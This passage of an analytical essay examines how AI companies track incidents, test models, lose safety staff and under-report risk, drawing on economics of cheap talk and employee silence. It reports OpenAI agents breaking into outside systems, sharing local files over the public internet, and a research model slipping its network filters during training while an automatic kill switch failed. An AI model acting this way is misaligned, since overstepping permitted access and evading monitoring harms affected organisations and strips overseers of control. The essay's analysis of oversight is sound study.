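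Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, while the second depends on how quickly people check what they have found and decide to pass it on. OpenAI said it had spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email then queued at the agency for almost 36 hours, in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

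Services Australia's own record makes 29 days look less unusual. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. Those breaches came under a different reporting scheme, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI also knew of a weakness in somebody else's server, which another intruder could have used while the agency remained unaware.

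A later case suggests that OpenAI improved at the part it could control most easily, which was how soon it told those affected after discovering an incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had got into a New South Wales government website in June, and told the state government after a 48-hour review. The delay after discovery had fallen from at least 29 days to two. The delay before discovery had grown to at least 91 days, but this doesn't mean the investigators were slowing down. In a blog post quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI said it was working back through its records "month by month", so the search would turn up older incidents as it went on.

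That review is itself a large backlog. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 graphics chips, which costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems filter the cases before people look at them. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and expected to notify more, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A notice doesn't always mean a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information was supposed to be public.

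The 50 petabytes is the total amount of data to review, and the 100 organisations are those notified so far. To estimate when the review might end, outsiders would need to know how much data is still unread and how much OpenAI reviews each week. OpenAI has said only that the review will take months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

### Less time to test

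The best-known evidence of shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It had also automated some of its tests.

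The two sides were talking about different quantities, testing time and coverage. Testing time is a flow of effort, and automation can get more out of each day, so coverage could hold steady over a shorter test period if machines can find what the testers used to find. The tester's remark about GPT-4 is a reason to doubt this, because some discoveries may depend on people having weeks to play with a model and get suspicious. Companies sometimes disclose how long outside testers had, but they do not seem to publish the full list of behaviours they think need testing, and outsiders cannot calculate coverage without it.

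In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity evaluations, meaning that it scored too well for the tests to tell it apart from a more capable model. A full score on a test for a dangerous ability is still a good reason to assume that the model has that ability. But the test can't show how much more dangerous the next model is, so somebody has to write a harder one. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, because readers couldn't have learned it from the number of tests alone.

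Other results arrive late or never appear. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document much like a system card, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that standardised evaluations for responsible AI were still rare among the major developers. Companies may run tests without publishing them, so these gaps are better evidence of what outsiders can check than of how much the companies test. Companies may have incentives to hold back bad news, but even one with nothing to hide may fall behind on its documentation when it releases models quickly.

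### Safety debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. By analogy, safety debt is the safety work that an organisation has put off, such as repairing a known weakness, updating an old test or investigating an odd result. The incident backlog shows only part of this debt, because a team may close an incident once it has found the cause and agreed on a remedy, even if the remedy is not due until next quarter.

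OpenAI's disclosures contain signs of such debt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in April 2026 a group of the company's agents that was supposed to use only local files shared them through the public internet. The message-board activity of late May and the June intrusions in Australia followed. OpenAI later conceded that in some cases its models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". It isn't clear how much of this was debt in the strict sense, because a company can only put off fixing a problem it has recognised.

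A failure on 20 September is similarly ambiguous. One of OpenAI's research models got round its network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and Tom's Hardware reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Only the maintenance records would show whether anybody had tested the switch since the training system last changed. If nobody had, this was skipped maintenance of the kind that Repenning and Sterman describe, but if somebody had tested it the week before, it was bad luck or a new fault.

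OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This is the hard way out of the capability trap, because the company accepts slower progress now to rebuild what it had let deteriorate. The pause also stops those models from producing new incidents while investigators work through the old ones. A pause like this reduces the backlog more than the same number of weeks of extra effort would, if the company uses the time for repairs.

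Postponed work is often more expensive. At $500,000 a day, three months of searching old records would cost about $45 million, and that covers only finding out what happened. Nobody knows what it would have cost to monitor those runs properly at the time, so this doesn't prove that prevention would have been cheaper, though it would also have spared the affected organisations.

Companies usually report a flow, the fixes they have already made. OpenAI says it has tightened internet restrictions, separated its research environments and expanded monitoring. None of the large AI companies appears to publish the number of known weaknesses it has yet to fix. Companies have good reason to withhold the details, which attackers could use, but they could still publish the number of unfixed weaknesses and their typical age. OpenAI's framework goes some way towards this by allowing a report on a behaviour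 before the company has fully solved it.

### Losing the people who know

Teams build skill and experience slowly but can lose them quickly. Suppose a safety team has 40 people with an average of three years' experience on the team, or 120 person-years in total. If ten people with five years each leave and ten newcomers replace them, the team still has 40 members but only 70 person-years of experience. If only those who left knew why a certain test existed, their successors may well drop it to save time.

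In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two safety teams, first Superalignment, which worked on controlling future AI systems much smarter than people, and then AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had also shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. That team worked out whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

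Both sides agree that senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI adds that its research leaders for these risks, and for AI that improves itself, all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. The two sides disagree partly about whether people in different groups who share a boss are still a team.

For the company's internal model of risk, it matters more whether anyone still assesses risk across the whole company. Constantin argues that no single team now does. Jain may do so herself, and specialists working alongside engineers in their field may well spot problems sooner. But build-ups that span several groups are easier to miss. If the cyber and biology groups each borrow testers from the other when they are busy, both may report that they can cope, even though the company as a whole has too few testers.

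Several senior people have also left. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites the Financial Times on the recent departures of the chief futurist Joshua Achiam, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and Heidecke. Journalists report exits like these and companies announce new hires, so outsiders get a patchy record of who joins and leaves. They rarely learn how many people work on safety or how long they have done it. An auditor could ask for both. It would also help to pick ten old tests at random and ask whether anyone still at the company can explain what each one is for.

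## How pay, deadlines and legal exposure shape what is reported

Suppose the engineer at the invented AI company knows exactly how bad her incident queue is. She may still understate the problem, because a frank report could delay a launch that her bonus depends on. Her manager knows about the bonus and discounts what she says. Economists have worked out how much information this kind of exchange can convey.

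### Why precise reports stop being believable

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender faces no direct penalty for any message, and the receiver can't check it. The sender can tell the truth if both want the same action, but if they want somewhat different actions, the sender can credibly reveal only which of a few ranges the truth lies in.

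Suppose the risk of a failure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Management wants its precautions to match the risk, while the employee wants management to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between what management does and what that side wants, as in a version of the model in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes.

Exact numbers don't work here because, if management believed them, an employee who saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. Management would learn to add 0.1, so she would report 0.3, and so on until the numbers meant nothing.

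Two messages, "low" and "high", do work. Suppose "low" means any risk up to a cut-off *c*. On hearing "low", management acts as if the risk were *c*/2, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" it acts as if the risk were (1 + *c*)/2. An employee who sees a risk of exactly *c* must find the two responses equally good, or people just to one side of the cut-off would switch messages. The action she wants, *c* − 0.1, therefore lies halfway between them:

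*c* − 0.1 = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2].

This gives *c* = 0.7. So "low" covers everything from 0 to 0.7, and management responds to it as if the risk were 0.35.

A third message wouldn't be believable. By the same reasoning, each range must be 0.4 narrower than the one below it, four times the gap between what the two sides want. Two ranges with widths of 0.7 and 0.3 fit. Three would need widths of about 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, and a width can't be negative. If the employee wanted management to act as if the risk were only 0.01 lower, she could send up to seven believable messages. With a gap of 0.25 or more, nothing she says is informative.

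The employee loses from this too. Her average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if she always told the exact truth and management believed her. She would promise to be honest before she knew the risk, but nothing would make her keep the promise once she had seen a bad number.

Nobody in the model is deceived, because management understands that "low" may mean 0.65, but an outsider who reads the same word in a published report may take it to mean 0.1. The model also slightly overstates how much people withhold. In laboratory versions of it, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang found in 2006 that senders revealed more than predicted, although their messages still became less informative as interests diverged.

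### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

An employee can distort a report even if she doesn't care what management does with it. In Prendergast (1993), *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the distortion arises because the boss has to judge her work. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and pays a worker to investigate it. The harder she works, the better her estimate will be. If nobody will ever learn the true value, he can reward hard work only by paying her more when her estimate is close to his. Once she has some idea of what he thinks, she can expect to earn more by shifting her reported estimate towards his.

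Suppose the engineer estimates from her tests that a safeguard has a 30% chance of failing, and gathers from her boss's remarks that he would say 10%. She reports 20%. He is reassured that her figure is close to his, unaware that his remarks influenced it.

Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. In the model, decisions also become more centralised, because there is less to gain from delegating to people who repeat their manager's views. The problem is smaller where outcomes are known soon. A company can score an engineer's forecast of next month's incidents against the actual number, but it may never find out whether her estimate of the risk of a catastrophe was accurate.

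### Injuries that never reach the log

Researchers can measure the distortion in workplace injury reports because an injured worker often leaves a second record with a doctor or an insurer. Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti (2008) compared the two kinds of record for 38 contractors on a large construction project in the north-western United States. They also surveyed about 1,400 of the contractors' employees on how seriously their firm took safety. Firms with a poor safety climate had left 81% of the injuries they should have recorded out of their official logs, compared with 47% at firms with a good one. Contractors have a financial reason to under-report, since a low injury rate helps them win work and can cut their insurance costs.

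Workers also hide injuries from their employers. Probst and Armando Estrada (2010) asked 425 people in five industries about their accidents and found about 2.5 unreported accidents for every reported one. The ratio was higher where the safety climate was poor or supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. It relies on people's recollections, with no medical records to check them against, so it is less certain than the construction figures. Among copper miners, Probst and Maja Graso (2013) linked pressure to produce with more negative attitudes towards reporting accidents.

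Many employers pay bonuses or give prizes for low injury counts. A case study by Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) suggests how this can lead to underreporting. Managers at the industrial sites they studied were aiming for no reported injuries. Of 98 workers doing similar jobs, fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% said that such a problem had led to time off or restricted duties. Some feared reprisals or losing their usual job. Others thought pain was just part of the work, which is a different kind of distortion.

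Workers may respond more to the threat of punishment for an injury than to the loss of a safety prize. In the best direct comparison, Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentice carpenters, of whom fewer than half said that injuries on their site were reported all or most of the time. Reporting was half as common on sites that disciplined workers for getting hurt, but the team otherwise found little connection between reporting and incentive schemes. The survey covered apprentices at one point in time, though, and a carpenter's prize is tiny compared with an executive's bonus, so the finding may not apply to executives.

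The safety record behind a bonus can also be misleading when every injury is counted correctly. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, by its own measures of how often incidents happened and how severe they could have been. It paid its executives safety bonuses, and they gave up some of the money after a public outcry.

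### Undue pressure at Boeing

The FAA, America's aviation regulator, lets some of a manufacturer's engineers check aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays its "authorised representatives", but they are supposed to act for the FAA and be honest with it.

In November 2016, while seeking approval for the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed some of its employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft after two crashes killed 346 people, and the committee published them in its 2020 report.

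The second number makes the first harder to interpret. Somebody who is afraid to report pressure may also be afraid to admit it in the company's own survey, so 39% may be too low. It may also be too high, because people with a complaint may have been more willing to respond. Boeing deserves some credit for asking, but the FAA had delegated work to these engineers, and the public learned their answers only through a whistleblower and a congressional inquiry.

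The committee also found that Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator. Anyone at Boeing who described a new flight-control feature as a big change therefore put that money at risk. MCAS, the feature involved in both crashes, did not appear in the manuals pilots received.

### Shares, launch dates and exit agreements

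AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in instalments over several years. Suppose the engineer at the invented company owns $2 million of shares and has another $2 million yet to vest. If she thinks a formal complaint would raise her chance of dismissal by 5 percentage points, complaining would cost her $100,000 on average. If she thinks publicity about the problem would cut the share price by 10%, going public would cost her up to $400,000 more.

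But a disaster could make her shares worthless, so she also has a financial reason to get the problem fixed. Owning shares probably discourages her more from telling outsiders than from telling her boss, at least while there is still time to fix it without delaying the launch.

An engineer's incentive to understate risk can grow as the launch date approaches. Suppose that six months before launch she wants management to act as if the risk were 0.01 lower than it is, and that in the final week, with her bonus at stake, she wants management to act as if it were 0.1 lower. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the number of believable messages drops from seven to two. Management then gets its vaguest information when it is making the final decision, even if nobody has become less honest.

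In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign extremely broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity that had already vested. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the terms would have barred employees indefinitely from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to investigate the company's agreements. According to The Information, OpenAI has since dropped the policy that tied equity to non-disparagement. People who left under the old terms and said little to researchers at the time may therefore be worth interviewing again.

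### Company policies and whistleblower law

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic followed about a year later, and OpenAI has since updated its own. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked AI companies what their policies covered. OpenAI answered that it protected credible safety concerns even when no rule had been broken, and concerns about pressure to compromise safety standards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also ticked the box for misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, but OpenAI did not. xAI ticked only violations of the law. OpenAI also said its policy set no timetable for acknowledging or resolving a report, and its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though not those to regulators.

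Companies' accounts of their own whistleblowing rules are close to a pure espoused theory, meaning what an organisation says it does rather than what it does. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to publish how often people use the internal channels and what happens to their reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identifies another weakness in that reports at OpenAI went through the legal team, whose job is also to defend the company. When Koch's group campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which he declined to name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

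California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these protections legal force. A developer of frontier models may not punish an employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

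The protection is narrow in a few ways:

- It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety lead at the invented company would almost certainly qualify. A contractor who stumbles on the same problem probably wouldn't.
- An employee worried about a growing backlog may struggle to show a "specific and substantial" danger, because no single incident in the queue need be very dangerous.
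- Journalists and outside evaluators aren't on the list of people an employee may tell. The law would not obviously help someone dismissed for talking too freely to an embedded assessor.

California's older whistleblower statute covers far more employees, but only when they report lawbreaking. SB 53 expands what they can report by adding new legal requirements. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. An employee who knows that a public risk statement is false can now report it as a violation.

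A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and in 2025 the EU opened a secure channel for reports about AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect disclosures about dangers to public safety, public health or national security even where no law had been broken. It would also make contracts that waive those rights unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold support the bill, but acknowledge that it would probably not cover highly speculative future harms or disclosures to the media. They cite the SEC in support of such laws, since it has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. AI employees may need awards on that scale, because protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a fall in the value of their shares.

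Legal exposure also affects what people write down. An email that calls a model unsafe may later become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer will tell staff to phone instead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes critics' evidence that some insurers have encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks that well-designed insurance could nonetheless make the industry safer. This is a problem for anyone trying to elicit an organisation's internal model of risk, because a thin written record may mean that staff had few concerns or that lawyers advised against writing them down.

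### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Companies sometimes ask their own staff whether a model has become dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

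METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the questionnaire. Respondents read at the start that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety framework. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and the most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

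An employee who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 had put it at 45%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence. Even without any distortion from incentives, the form had reduced their opinions to something like the "low" of the worked example.

Five of the 16 did not tick that box at first. Anthropic followed up by direct message and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimate of the model's abilities on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which that person had not answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

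Even a friendly follow-up biases the results if it goes only to people who gave alarming answers. Suppose two of the five people who gave the alarming answer had misread the question, and so had two of the 11 who gave the reassuring one. Following up with only the five would correct the mistakes that made the model look too capable but leave those that made it look less capable than it was. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with all 16, or with a random few from each group.

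The respondents also had a stake in the result. A different result would have obliged Anthropic to make its risk reports more comprehensive, which would have meant more work and possibly delay, and Anthropic's staff typically own shares in the company. METR recommended reporting how much access respondents had to the model. It would also be useful to know how many of them worked on the launch.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the survey, such as months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR had its own incentives too, because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

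By the autumn, the dispute had moved from staff opinion to measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for automated AI research, so its verdict isn't directly comparable with February's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

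"Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know about because the estimate was so close to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

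The same argument continued over Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card appeared that month. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagreed, citing METR's recent estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He accepted the company's decision on biological weapons and thinks its judgements are mostly good, but describes the process as collecting a lot of data "and then we vibe". A company that decides this way needs to be especially careful about who takes part in the decision.

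Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but both would justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

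### Reasons to exaggerate

Some people benefit when others overestimate a risk. The safety lead at the invented company wants more testers, and an alarming report can help her get them. If she wants management to act as if the risk were 0.1 higher than it is, reversing the bias in the earlier calculation means she reports any risk above 0.3 as "high". A manager who knows this will discount her warnings, even when the risk is 0.95.

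Safety teams compete with other teams for resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* discloses how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. A safety researcher who wants that share to double has a reason to stress the danger, but one who honestly believes the danger is large would ask for the same thing. So it is more useful to ask her what result would convince her that 6% was enough.

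Employees can also exaggerate what the technology does for them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned from informal polls and interviews that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. By the company's benchmark index, its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. But METR has good reason to distrust self-reported gains. In its 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

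The February survey looks odd next to these polls. Anthropic's staff gave very large numbers when asked how much AI helped them, but ended up giving reassuring answers when asked whether a model could replace a junior colleague. The questions were about different models, several months apart, and a tool can be extremely helpful without being able to replace anyone. Still, an interviewer could learn a lot by asking the same person both questions on the same day.

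A company may benefit from publicising its model's dangers, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity this way in 2019, when it delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Warnings may also encourage rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

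Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace of development, and President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". The theory that AI companies play up their technology's power for publicity doesn't explain Anthropic's August risk report very well. If Anthropic had wanted its AI to sound as powerful as possible, it could have announced that research was going about twice as fast, which its private estimate supported, but it chose more modest wording. Nor does the theory easily explain employees such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Someone who leaves usually gives up any unvested shares, though a resignation can also bring attention and a new career.

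Securities law adds a more routine incentive. A company that sells shares to the American public must list the main risks in its prospectus, and investors can sue if it omits something important. Lawyers therefore list almost everything, because warning about a risk that never materialises does the company little harm, while omitting one that does materialise can ruin it. Anthropic was preparing to go public in November 2026, so its share-offering documents are subject to the same pressure, and a sentence in them about catastrophic misuse is weak evidence that anyone at the company is seriously worried about it.

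Such lists are somewhat informative. John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that American companies facing greater risks devoted more of their filings to describing them. The bigger problem is that a broad warning can hide a specific fact. US courts have allowed investors to sue companies, including Alphabet and Facebook, for describing an event as merely possible when it had allegedly already happened. Anthropic found three break-ins in its own test runs, so a prospectus warning only that its models "could" gain unauthorised access to other people's systems would sound candid but leave out what the company already knew.

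## How reputation keeps concerns quiet

An employee with no shares, no bonus and a job for life may still understate a risk because she wants to seem competent. If she warns of a danger and nothing happens, she looks like a poor judge. Economists have studied this motive separately from financial incentives, and it can be enough to silence an otherwise honest person.

### Why "safe" is the safer answer

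Suppose the engineer at the invented AI company and her colleagues all think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. She then notices a warning sign in its logs. Signs of this kind are right 80% of the time, which means that they appear in 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would show the sign. But 180 of the 900 safe ones would show it too. The chance that this model is dangerous is therefore

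80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

The sign has tripled her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe, but the model is still more likely to be safe. If her colleagues will judge her by whether she turns out to be right, her best answer is "safe", which has a 69% chance of being correct. She would have said the same if she had seen no sign at all, so they learn nothing from her answer.

This is a simple case of the model in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006). An expert reports on her private information and wants her audience to think that information is good. The audience later learns the truth and revises its opinion of her. If her information is right 80% of the time, she will report it honestly only if the shared estimate beforehand was between 20% and 80%. If it is right 95% of the time, the range widens to between 5% and 95%, and she would speak up about the new model.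 Unlike Prendergast's "yes man", who copies his boss because nobody will ever learn the truth, this expert hides what she knows even though her audience will learn it.

She can't easily avoid this problem by giving a probability. If she says "31%", her colleagues can work out that she saw a sign, and if the model proves safe, they may conclude that she sees signs that aren't there. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts with more detailed information also usually can't convey all of it. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme prediction looks like a mistake. Experts who know how good they are may be tempted to exaggerate instead, because able people tend to hold more extreme views and they want to look able.

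A 31% chance of a serious failure might be reason enough to delay a launch. But an engineer who only wants to be right treats a false alarm and a missed danger as equally bad, so she says "safe". When several engineers stay silent, more evidence is lost, because each independent sign multiplies the odds of danger by four. If four of five engineers had each seen a sign and the fifth had not, the chance of danger would be about 88%, yet each of the four, knowing only about her own sign, would say "safe". Any two of the four who told each other in private what they had seen would put the danger at 64% and have a reason to speak.

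In the model, the truth comes out whatever the expert says, but in a company, a warning that people act on may prevent the failure that would have proved it right. The engineer who gave the warning then seems to have delayed a launch for nothing.

### Looking like an alarmist

People may also keep quiet because they fear seeming biased. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, imagines an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but the decision maker suspects that the adviser always argues for one side. Morris's example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, and who worries about what people will think if she says so. Similarly, an employee at an AI company might worry that executives will dismiss her as an alarmist if she raises a safety concern.

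Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, and her sign is again right 80% of the time. If the executive is sure she is unbiased, her warning raises his estimate of danger from 50% to 80%. If he thinks there is a 50% chance she would have warned him whatever she saw, the warning raises his estimate only to 60%.

Each warning also makes him more suspicious of her. In Morris's model this happens even when the warning proves correct, because an alarmist would have given it too. Accurate warnings therefore can't repair a reputation for alarmism, though being right can repair one for inaccuracy. She may hold back today's concern so that he will listen to a bigger one next year. If she cares enough about those later decisions, her advice today conveys no information, even though her only aim is to get the decisions right.

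Concern for reputation also has benefits. Morris points out that it restrains biased advisers and helps the decision maker identify them. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take an unwelcome position for the sake of their reputation. A researcher surrounded by optimists might object to a launch partly to look independent, so an interviewer needs to know what a person's colleagues admire before guessing which way that person's answers are skewed.

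### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about a concern they thought was important. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up.

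Asked why they had kept quiet, twelve people said they feared being labelled, for instance as troublemakers or complainers. Eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, nine feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight didn't want to hurt somebody else. These differences are too small to rank the reasons, but punishment was only one of several, so a law against dismissing people who speak up wouldn't help an employee who keeps quiet to avoid embarrassing a colleague.

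Milliken and colleagues suggest that people fear being labelled because of the consequences. Co-workers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, so she finds it harder to get their help and does her job less well. Her credibility then falls further, in an amplifying loop that she may not be able to reverse by keeping quiet from then on.

The 85% who had stayed silent come from a sample that does not represent employees in general. The team recruited participants from part-time MBA classes, told them the study was about when people speak to those above them, and entered them in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. People with a story about silence may have been keener to take part. Some older research also found that employees who want promotion filter bad news more, which could make MBA students unusually quiet. Much of what participants kept to themselves had little to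 do with safety. Fifteen people mentioned the poor performance of a colleague or boss, the most common subject, and eleven mentioned pay.

Of the 34, 26 said that other employees also knew about the problem and felt uncomfortable raising it. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reports from employees, because management can be unaware of a problem that employees widely discuss among themselves.

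Many people follow rules about speaking up that nobody ever taught them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied these rules in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. They found that such beliefs are widespread and help to explain silence beyond what other known causes explain. Larsen, in *In the Presence of Power*, puts the number of interviews at 190 and summarises five beliefs:

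- The boss designed the current way of working, so a suggestion will sound like personal criticism.
- Nobody should speak without solid data and a complete solution.
- Speaking up in front of the boss's own superiors is insubordinate.
- Speaking up in front of people from outside the team embarrasses the boss.
- Speaking up harms a career.

An engineer who believes she needs solid data before speaking up will not mention the first odd incident, when a warning would be most useful. If she also believes she shouldn't embarrass her boss in front of outsiders, she will be careful with an auditor, even one who has promised her confidentiality.

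Employees who hold back concerns may truthfully tell an interviewer that they aren't afraid to speak. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of fear. It would be better to ask an engineer when she last considered raising something but decided it wasn't the right moment.

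Later work by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan points to a sense of powerlessness as a reason employees stay quiet. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, they ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. The experiment is valuable because a survey alone can't easily show whether feeling powerless makes people quiet or staying quiet makes them feel powerless.

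### The hospital units with the most errors

The best-known evidence that silence distorts safety figures comes from hospitals. In a study of drug errors published in 1996, Amy Edmondson expected nursing teams with better leaders and better relationships to make fewer errors.

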